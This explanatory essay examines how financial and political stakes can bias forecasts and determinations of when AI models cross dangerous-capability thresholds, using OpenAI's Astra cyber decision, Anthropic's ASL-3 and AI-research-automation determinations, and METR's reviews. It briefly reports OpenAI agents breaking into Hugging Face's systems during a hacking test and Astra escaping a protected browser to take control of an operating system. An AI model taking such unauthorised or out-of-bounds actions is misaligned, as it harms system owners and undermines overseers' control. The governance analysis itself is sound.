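# Incentives and motivated bias in forecasting when AI reaches dangerous capabilities

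## What is a threshold forecast, and how can a stake distort it?

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which are policies naming dangerous abilities that their models might acquire, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of such an ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A safety framework lists the developer's thresholds and the safeguards for each. A threshold forecast states when AI models will cross a capability threshold, or how likely they are to cross it by a given date. Developers, officials, campaigners, academics and testing organisations all make these forecasts, and many of them gain or lose depending on the date they give.

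METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025, and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. The frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

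### A biological-weapons threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, among other dangers. As METR reproduces the text, a model reaches OpenAI's High level when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), enough to let that person create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the next level, Critical, when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it could carry out the whole engineering process without a human if connected to laboratory equipment.

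If a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI must withhold it from release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and must protect it with appropriate security controls during development. If a model crosses the Critical threshold, OpenAI must install safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. For these models, the company plans to maintain security controls and filters that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users, and to constantly try to break its own safeguards. The policy also sets out a more ambitious standard for the whole industry: a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic harm by individuals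 or small teams significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for this threshold but does not guarantee it. Earlier versions of the policy went further, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The consequences of crossing a threshold therefore depend on the framework and its version.

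### Forecasts, determinations and precaution

A threshold determination is a developer's formal decision that a threshold has been met, or must be treated as met. Readers often confuse it with a forecast, but OpenAI has published clear examples of each. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* made a forecast about models that OpenAI had not yet released, stating that the company expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology. Fortune (2025) reported the same expectation in June of that year. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in a model named Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, it issued a determination in *Path to Astra*, stating that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

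The August statement was a weaker claim, a precautionary determination. This is a decision to apply a threshold's safeguards because nobody can rule out a crossing, without claiming that one has occurred. Let *T* be the date on which a model first crosses the threshold. A forecast gives the probability that *T* falls before some future date. A determination that a crossing has occurred is a claim that *T* has passed, while a precautionary determination is only a claim that the probability of this is too high to neglect. Someone who puts that probability at 15% can honestly order the safeguards while declining to say that the model has crossed the threshold.

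These statements can also be wrong in different ways. Events can show that a forecast was early or late, and further testing can show that a model never had the ability a developer credited it with. Neither result refutes a precautionary determination, which is a claim about the state of the evidence. Anyone who counts such a determination as a crossing will date the crossing too early and mark down forecasters who expected a later one. The categories can be hard to separate in practice. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic declared a threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

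### Where forecasts enter

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that starts work only after a model crosses the threshold will have to delay the model or release it without them. OpenAI published its biology forecast in the same post that described the protections it was preparing. The forecast date matters partly because such preparations are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

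How often a company tests its models also depends on forecasts, though less visibly. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. How far is sufficient depends on how fast abilities grow. Anthropic now commits to reporting on risks every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If models could go from clearly safe to dangerous in four months, a fixed six-month interval could miss the change. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty, but the right size for that margin also depends partly on how fast abilities are expected to grow.

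Lawmakers need forecasts because they write rules for models that do not exist yet. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached. Raman and colleagues note that some rules use computing power as a first filter, and a legislator who picks a figure for computing power is in effect forecasting what abilities will come with it. Newer proposals rely even more on forecasts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring companies to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model. Nobody can test a model before training it, so part of that assessment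 would have to be a forecast.

### From a stake to a date

A stake is anything a forecaster gains or loses depending on what they forecast, such as money, access, status or influence on policy. A prize for accuracy is not a stake in this sense, because it rewards whichever date turns out to be right.

Suppose a forecaster named Mara runs biology testing at an AI company. The company's models scored 40 out of 100 on a test of laboratory problem-solving a year ago, 50 six months ago and 60 today. The biologists she consults disagree about what score would mean real help to a novice, with answers that range from 70 to 90 and centre on 80. If scores keep rising by ten points every six months, models will reach 70 in six months, 80 in twelve and 90 in eighteen. Her honest forecast is therefore twelve months, give or take six. But reaching the threshold would delay a product, and she holds shares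 in the company, so she has a financial reason to favour a late date.

**Motivated reasoning** is unintentionally weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants. Mara suspects that some test questions leaked into the training data and inflated the scores. She investigates, finds a real leak and takes ten points off every result. The latest score is now 50, and she forecasts that models will reach 80 in eighteen months. Her team may also have failed to draw out everything the models can do, which would make the scores too low. She does not check this, because eighteen months already seems reasonable to her. If she had checked and found ten missing points, her forecast would have returned to twelve months. She believes her forecast and can defend every step she took, but her choice of when to stop checking biased it. Developers know that tests can miss abilities, since seven of the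 twelve frameworks in METR's comparison state an intention to elicit a model's full abilities.

In **strategic misreporting**, the forecaster's belief doesn't change. Mara still thinks twelve months, but she publishes eighteen because the later date suits the company. An outsider sees the same number as if she had persuaded herself of it. The difference matters for any remedy, because a penalty for lying might deter Mara from misreporting but would do nothing if she believed her own forecast.

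**Selection effects** can skew a group's forecast even if everyone is honest and nobody changes their mind. Suppose Mara has two colleagues who see the same test scores as she does. One thinks a score of 70 is enough to help a novice and forecasts six months, while the other thinks it takes a 90 and forecasts eighteen. With Mara's forecast of twelve months, the team's average is twelve. The colleague who forecasts six months finds the company reckless and leaves for a campaign group. The team's average rises to fifteen months, and the campaign group gains an expert who sincerely forecasts six. Who applies for a job can skew a group's forecast as easily as whom the employer picks.

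**The choice of what to measure** can change the forecast date before anyone weighs any evidence. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Uplift is the improvement in a person's success that comes from access to the new model, and it is smaller when the baseline already includes a capable chatbot. Mara might forecast a crossing in twelve months against the tools of 2021 and in twenty-four against last year's free chatbots. Both baselines are reasonable, but if she chooses the second because she prefers the later date, her stake has biased the forecast even if her arithmetic is correct.

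OpenAI has proposed limits on AI capabilities based on perplexity, an index of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying the news site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki volunteered these two weaknesses, and nothing here shows that OpenAI chose the index for its own benefit. But the published values come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, so a forecast built on them would be hard for anyone outside the company to check.

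**The choice of what to publish** comes last. Mara writes an honest report with both baselines and the full range of dates. Her company releases only the twenty-four-month result, or a sentence saying it expects no crossing in the next few months. Either statement is accurate, but it leaves readers expecting a later date than Mara does. Companies have good reasons to withhold some material, because a detailed account of what a model can do in biology might help someone who wants to cause harm. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to protect public safety or intellectual property, and it promises to disclose that each redaction exists, with a brief justification where possible. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company left something out for safety or because the omission suited it.

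If Mara had the opposite stake, the same routes would lead to an early date. At a campaign group or a firm that sells safety tests, she might look hard for abilities her team had failed to draw out, find ten points, neglect the leak and forecast six months.

### A reason to check, not a proof

A forecaster's stake is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Mara reaches eighteen months if she deceives herself and publishes the same figure if she lies, but her colleague honestly believes it and may be right. A reader who knows about a stake can tell which way it would distort a forecast, but not by how much, and the distortion may be zero. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract a standard six months from every developer's forecast or add six to every campaigner's. Ignoring everyone with a stake would be even worse, since most of the people who have seen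 the unreleased models work for the companies that built them. The sensible response is to be less sure of the date and look at how the forecaster arrived at it.

Experts take seriously the danger that a stake will distort a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a survey from September and October 2024 in which 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest went to AI researchers outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds averaged 1.54, the second-highest agreement in the survey. The statement that AI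 companies may "(intentionally or unintentionally)" downplay risks to stay below risk thresholds averaged 1.44. About 118 people answered each of these two statements.

This is evidence of what experts fear. The survey did not examine any company's conduct, and neither statement was about when a threshold would be crossed. The wording also made agreement easy, since denying that a conflict of interest *can* influence something takes a lot of confidence. Schuett and colleagues combined intentional and unintentional downplaying in one statement, so it is unclear whether respondents had lying or self-deception in mind.

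Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, and the sectors disagreed on some questions. Private-sector participants gave an average rating of 0.67 to the statement that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate, compared with 1.46 among everyone else. The gap could come from commercial interest or from knowing the tests better.

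## What do AI developers gain or lose when a threshold is declared?

Developers usually decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and each decision affects what they can sell and when. A crossing triggers expensive safeguards, which gives developers a reason to declare it late, but a declaration can also benefit the company that makes it.

### Reasons to want a late date

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it had to tell investors about risks to its business, including that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so a leading developer that delays a model by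 a month loses about a quarter of its lead over them.

Safeguards can also drive away customers, because filters that block dangerous requests sometimes block harmless ones. And a declaration creates a legal record, so a company that formally declared a model dangerous and then safeguarded it poorly would find it hard to claim it didn't know the risk. Anthropic has told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Laws that make developers publish their thresholds, such as California's Senate Bill 53, also let officials hold them to what they published.

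### Reasons to want an early date

A model powerful enough to be dangerous also attracts buyers and investors. In February 2026, OpenAI for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Blockchain News, a minor trade site, covered this as good news in *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*, mistaking a danger rating for a mark of quality.

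An early declaration may also protect a company from blame. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. After such an incident, a developer that had already declared the danger and added safeguards will be easier to defend than one that had called its model safe. A reputation for caution also has commercial value. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to watch whether safeguards slow its releases. A developer that already has strong safeguards may also gain from a law that forces its competitors to adopt them.

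Some developers worry about the harm these capabilities could cause, and that worry alone can lead them to declare a threshold early. An early declaration is therefore poor evidence of a commercial motive.

A forecast that models will soon cross a threshold can immediately make a company look powerful, and may win it a hearing with lawmakers. Safeguards are usually required only once the company determines that a model has crossed the threshold. A developer that cared only about money might therefore prefer early forecasts and late determinations. OpenAI's record in biology doesn't fit this pattern well, because the company published its forecast in June 2025 and treated a model as High the next month.

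### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They are meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards once a model crossed the threshold for helping novices make such weapons.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution and did not claim that the model had crossed this threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3, but was improving on tasks related to biological weapons. The company decided then to protect its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor on some of those tasks,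 and some outside testers thought it performed differently from any model they had tested. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company was not sure the model was dangerous but couldn't rule it out.

The ASL-3 safeguards were a real burden for Anthropic, though it gave no total cost. It added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that its policy anticipated. The filters used what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Claude was earning over $2 billion a year at the time, and Kaplan told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers." Anthropic kept the burden small by aiming the filters only at biological weapons at first and letting vetted customers apply for exemptions. It released a less capable model, Claude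 Sonnet 4, without ASL-3 because the model had not come close to the threshold in tests.

The declaration also let Anthropic release Opus 4 sooner. The policy then in force exempted a model from ASL-3 only if Anthropic had determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold, which takes longer to establish the closer a model gets. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could assume Opus 4 needed them and release it while testing continued. It kept the right to remove them if the model proved safe. Anthropic also gained practice at running the safeguards and publicity for its caution.

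None of this shows that Anthropic made its declaration for commercial reasons. When it launched the previous model, it had said that it might need the safeguards soon, and it gave preparation and practice as its reasons for acting early. But a company under commercial pressure could have made the same decision, so it is weak evidence about motive either way.

Whatever Anthropic's reasons, an earlier change to its policy had also reduced the work required before it could release Opus 4 under ASL-3. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that this promise included detailed tests to warn when a model was approaching the threshold. By May 2025 the policy contained general thresholds for ASL-4 but not those tests. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024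 had replaced the old promise, and that its board must approve any change to the policy.

### OpenAI's High and Critical decisions

OpenAI still released the models it rated High. In July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology from the start. OpenAI had announced its preparations a month earlier, so it bore much of the expense before the launch. When it made the cybersecurity decision in February 2026, it started a pilot programme to give trusted users access for cyber defence and offered $10 million in credits, an expense that may also have drawn security firms to its products. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since.

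The Critical decision on Astra, later sold as GPT-6 Astra, was more disruptive. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and extended its monitoring to everything the model did with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many workloads were still paused and that securing the company's research had caused "great cost and delays".

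Only part of this can be attributed to the threshold. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the slowdown each caused.

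OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began a restricted rollout on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement on 7 August. Unless Astra was ready to sell by 7 August, the declaration delayed it by less than four weeks. After the launch, OpenAI at first offered the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. When customers use the model through their own software, a flagged task stops.

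OpenAI also had something to gain. Its September announcement described a model with a perfect score on a hacking test and called it OpenAI's most aligned so far, meaning the most likely to stay within its instructions. A customer could read that as a safety notice or an advertisement. The August announcement came five days after OpenAI publicised Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). It also came less than a month after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had good reason to look careful. But the timing also has an innocent explanation, because a company tests a new model for danger at about the time it discovers what else the model can do.

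### How the policy sets the price

How much a developer gains or loses by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold depends on what the declaration triggers. Suppose a company thinks there is a 15% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. If it has, releasing it without safeguards would cost the company an average of $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business, so staying silent has an expected cost of $150 million. Suppose also that declaring would bring good publicity worth $50 million. A company that considers only its own finances will declare if doing so costs less than $200 million. It will therefore declare if its policy requires $40 million worth of safeguards, but stay silent if the policy requires a pause that costs $600 million.

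The figures are invented, but they show how two companies with the same evidence could make opposite declarations. A more conscientious company would also count the harm to others. If it estimated the total damage from an unprotected release at $5 billion, it would declare the threshold crossed even if it had to bear the cost of the pause.

Anthropic changed what it stands to lose by declaring a threshold in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. At the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, it now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. At the threshold for novel weapons, it promises to apply similar protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the threat. The plan for models that could dramatically speed up AI research is more demanding. It includes ambitious security projects and outside review,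 but no unconditional promise to stop.

The change to Anthropic's pause pledge plausibly gave the company less to lose by declaring a threshold crossed. This is an inference from the two policies. Anthropic gives a different reason for the change, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The pledge had not stopped Opus 4, because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. It mattered most for higher thresholds, where a company might have to declare a crossing before it knew how to make the model safe. The potential cost of a pause had also grown with the company. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion when it made the pledge, while Morningstar gives $965 billion for its most recent funding round before the share listing.

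A company that can declare a threshold without stopping has less reason to deny that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's November 2026 determination under the new rules is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Outsiders learn less from such a declaration, though, because a company might make it for many reasons, whereas a company that accepts a long pause probably believes its own warning.

### Is danger a sales pitch?

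Critics have suspected AI companies of using fear as advertising since 2019, when OpenAI held back a text generator called GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion column from 2026, says that OpenAI eventually released it and that the only result was more curiosity about the company. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in was part of the same campaign. He argued that OpenAI calls its technology dangerous to suggest that it is powerful and deserves investment and "privileged regulatory status". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a similar case about warnings of human extinction.

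OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman had a stake in the accusation because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and OpenAI later issued a similar warning about Astra.

Some of the suspicion about developers' warnings concerns regulation. In September 2026, the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from these warnings, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial-data firm PitchBook, thought they were courting investors before their share listings and using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, said the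 companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre and wanted to choose their own evaluators. Anthropic responded that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, accepts that many of the AI companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he fears governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the companies called for a slower pace just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks they are worried about both safety and their business.

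In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) called the marketing and regulation stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Some people have also risked money to give warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

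Alexander also shows that company leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. In 2013, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, though he did not work in the technology industry at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he warned that companies might neglect safety in a race to build the technology first.

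The survey and Amodei's early statements are good evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the danger to sell shares. The survey shows that many people without shares in an AI company take the risk seriously, though it would need matching figures for company staff to show that outsiders are equally worried. Amodei's early statements are stronger evidence about Amodei himself, since Anthropic, founded in 2021, cannot have caused a belief he held in 2013.

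Von Thun and Loke's argument holds even if the leaders are sincere, however, because a company can believe a warning and still choose the timing and wording that help it most. Safety-minded AI companies' forecasts could also lean towards early dates through a selection effect, if people who already worry about AI are more likely to start such companies.

Anthropic's share prospectus is mixed evidence on whether AI developers use talk of danger to attract investors. It contained 93 pages of risk factors, including the possibility of existential harm, which a critic could read as a display of power. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. That would be odd in a document written for investors if talk of danger were mainly a pitch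 to them. However, companies also write risk factors to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the prospectus is a poor guide to how they advertise.

Alexander's reply is much less relevant to the timing of a particular declaration. Neither Amodei's worries in 2013 nor a survey about extinction can show whether Opus 4 was close to a threshold in May 2025 or whether Astra crossed one in August 2026. The technical evidence bears directly on the timing. OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score came partly from test material in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra far outperformed its predecessor and found two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

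OpenAI began reporting the two new flaws to the people who maintain the software, who can check them whatever they think of OpenAI's motives. Deciding whether those results meet the Critical level takes more judgement. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. OpenAI's definition does not say how many systems are "many", so a developer that wanted an earlier or later date could interpret the word to suit.

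## What happened when Anthropic declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast?

In November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for the automation of AI research. It based the declaration on what it expected of models it had not yet built, because its policy allows an expected crossing to count as a crossing. It did not claim that any existing model had crossed the threshold.

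### A doubling that Anthropic may "observe or expect"

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double their baseline rate. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

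Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. A company moving at double the rate would therefore need an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this. Anthropic's overall pace had only about doubled, although in informal polls and interviews, employees who used its best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

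The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic must compare its current pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a capability score normally rose by 10 points a year, then by 13 a year after a breakthrough in training methods, and now rises by 20. The current pace is double the normal rate but only about 1.5 times the faster one. Someone at Anthropic must decide whether AI was already contributing significantly during the faster period, and that decision could move the crossing date by months.

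There is a good reason to count a forecast towards declaring a threshold met: test scores measure a model only after the research behind it is finished. Suppose AI help doubles the pace of a company's research on 1 January, and the company finishes a model every three months. The spring model still contains mostly last year's work. The summer model shows the full gain, but one high score could be luck. By the time the autumn model confirms the trend, the company has worked at the faster pace for nine months with safeguards it designed for the slower pace.

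However, the word "expect" leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. The rule sets no deadline for the doubling and no minimum probability. Two employees who both see a 60% chance of a doubling within a year could honestly disagree about whether they expect one. A determination made this way also records when the company's expectations changed, which may be long before the pace of progress doubles. Anyone who grades earlier forecasts of this threshold has to know whether the forecaster meant the change in expectations or the doubling itself.

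### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently, and its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for the tests to measure further progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

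On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. In it, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that this assessment concerned future models and that Anthropic had not designated any current model as over the threshold.

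A week later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the company said it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again, declaring the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and removing the sentence about not having designated any current model. Zinner, who compared the three versions of the prospectus, points out that the system card and the amendment can both be right, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

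The 10 November amendment also set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, valuing Anthropic at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Trading began on 19 November, and the sale raised $81 billion, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first main stage of building a model. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It would also try keeping each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard.

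### METR's reviews

METR had criticised Anthropic's treatment of this risk months before the determination. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR found too small and coarse to reveal much about the risk. It had also counted one missing answer as negative, which probably made the result look slightly more reassuring. And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

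METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation since the model's release supported this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to cover them. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, again found the support inadequate.

From mid-August to late October, METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November it published two documents, including its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

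METR calculated from figures in the private version of the August report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public phrase, "less than a factor of 2", was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.3. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

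In the other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The true figure could be on either side of 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters very little as evidence, and it matters under the policy only because the policy sets a threshold there.

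METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that estimate is right, Anthropic easily meets the condition that automation must explain much of any doubling. However, most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

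Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate, because it depended on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a jump at Mythos. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was judging evidence that ran to October, so her view doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing by July.

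### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR warned that the public would therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. The redactions included forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic's determination five days later rested on expectations of future models, so outsiders lack the evidence they would need to check it. Zinner adds that the prospectus does not specify which future models are meant, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

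Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

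His explanation is plausible, since a working method for doubling the pace of AI research would be very valuable to a competitor. A company with weak forecasts could offer the same explanation, but Anthropic left METR free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic also removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviewed another part of the August report for METR, although the terms let Anthropic block publication altogether. The reviewers did not change their conclusions.

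### Did Anthropic delay to avoid its obligations?

A company that wanted to delay the work required once a threshold is crossed would treat borderline results as falling short and declare the threshold met only when outsiders could see the doubling. Parts of the record fit this. Anthropic described a factor close to 2 as "less than a factor of 2" and made its determination only after METR had published. The miscounted survey answer in February probably erred in the same direction, though a single answer is very little evidence.

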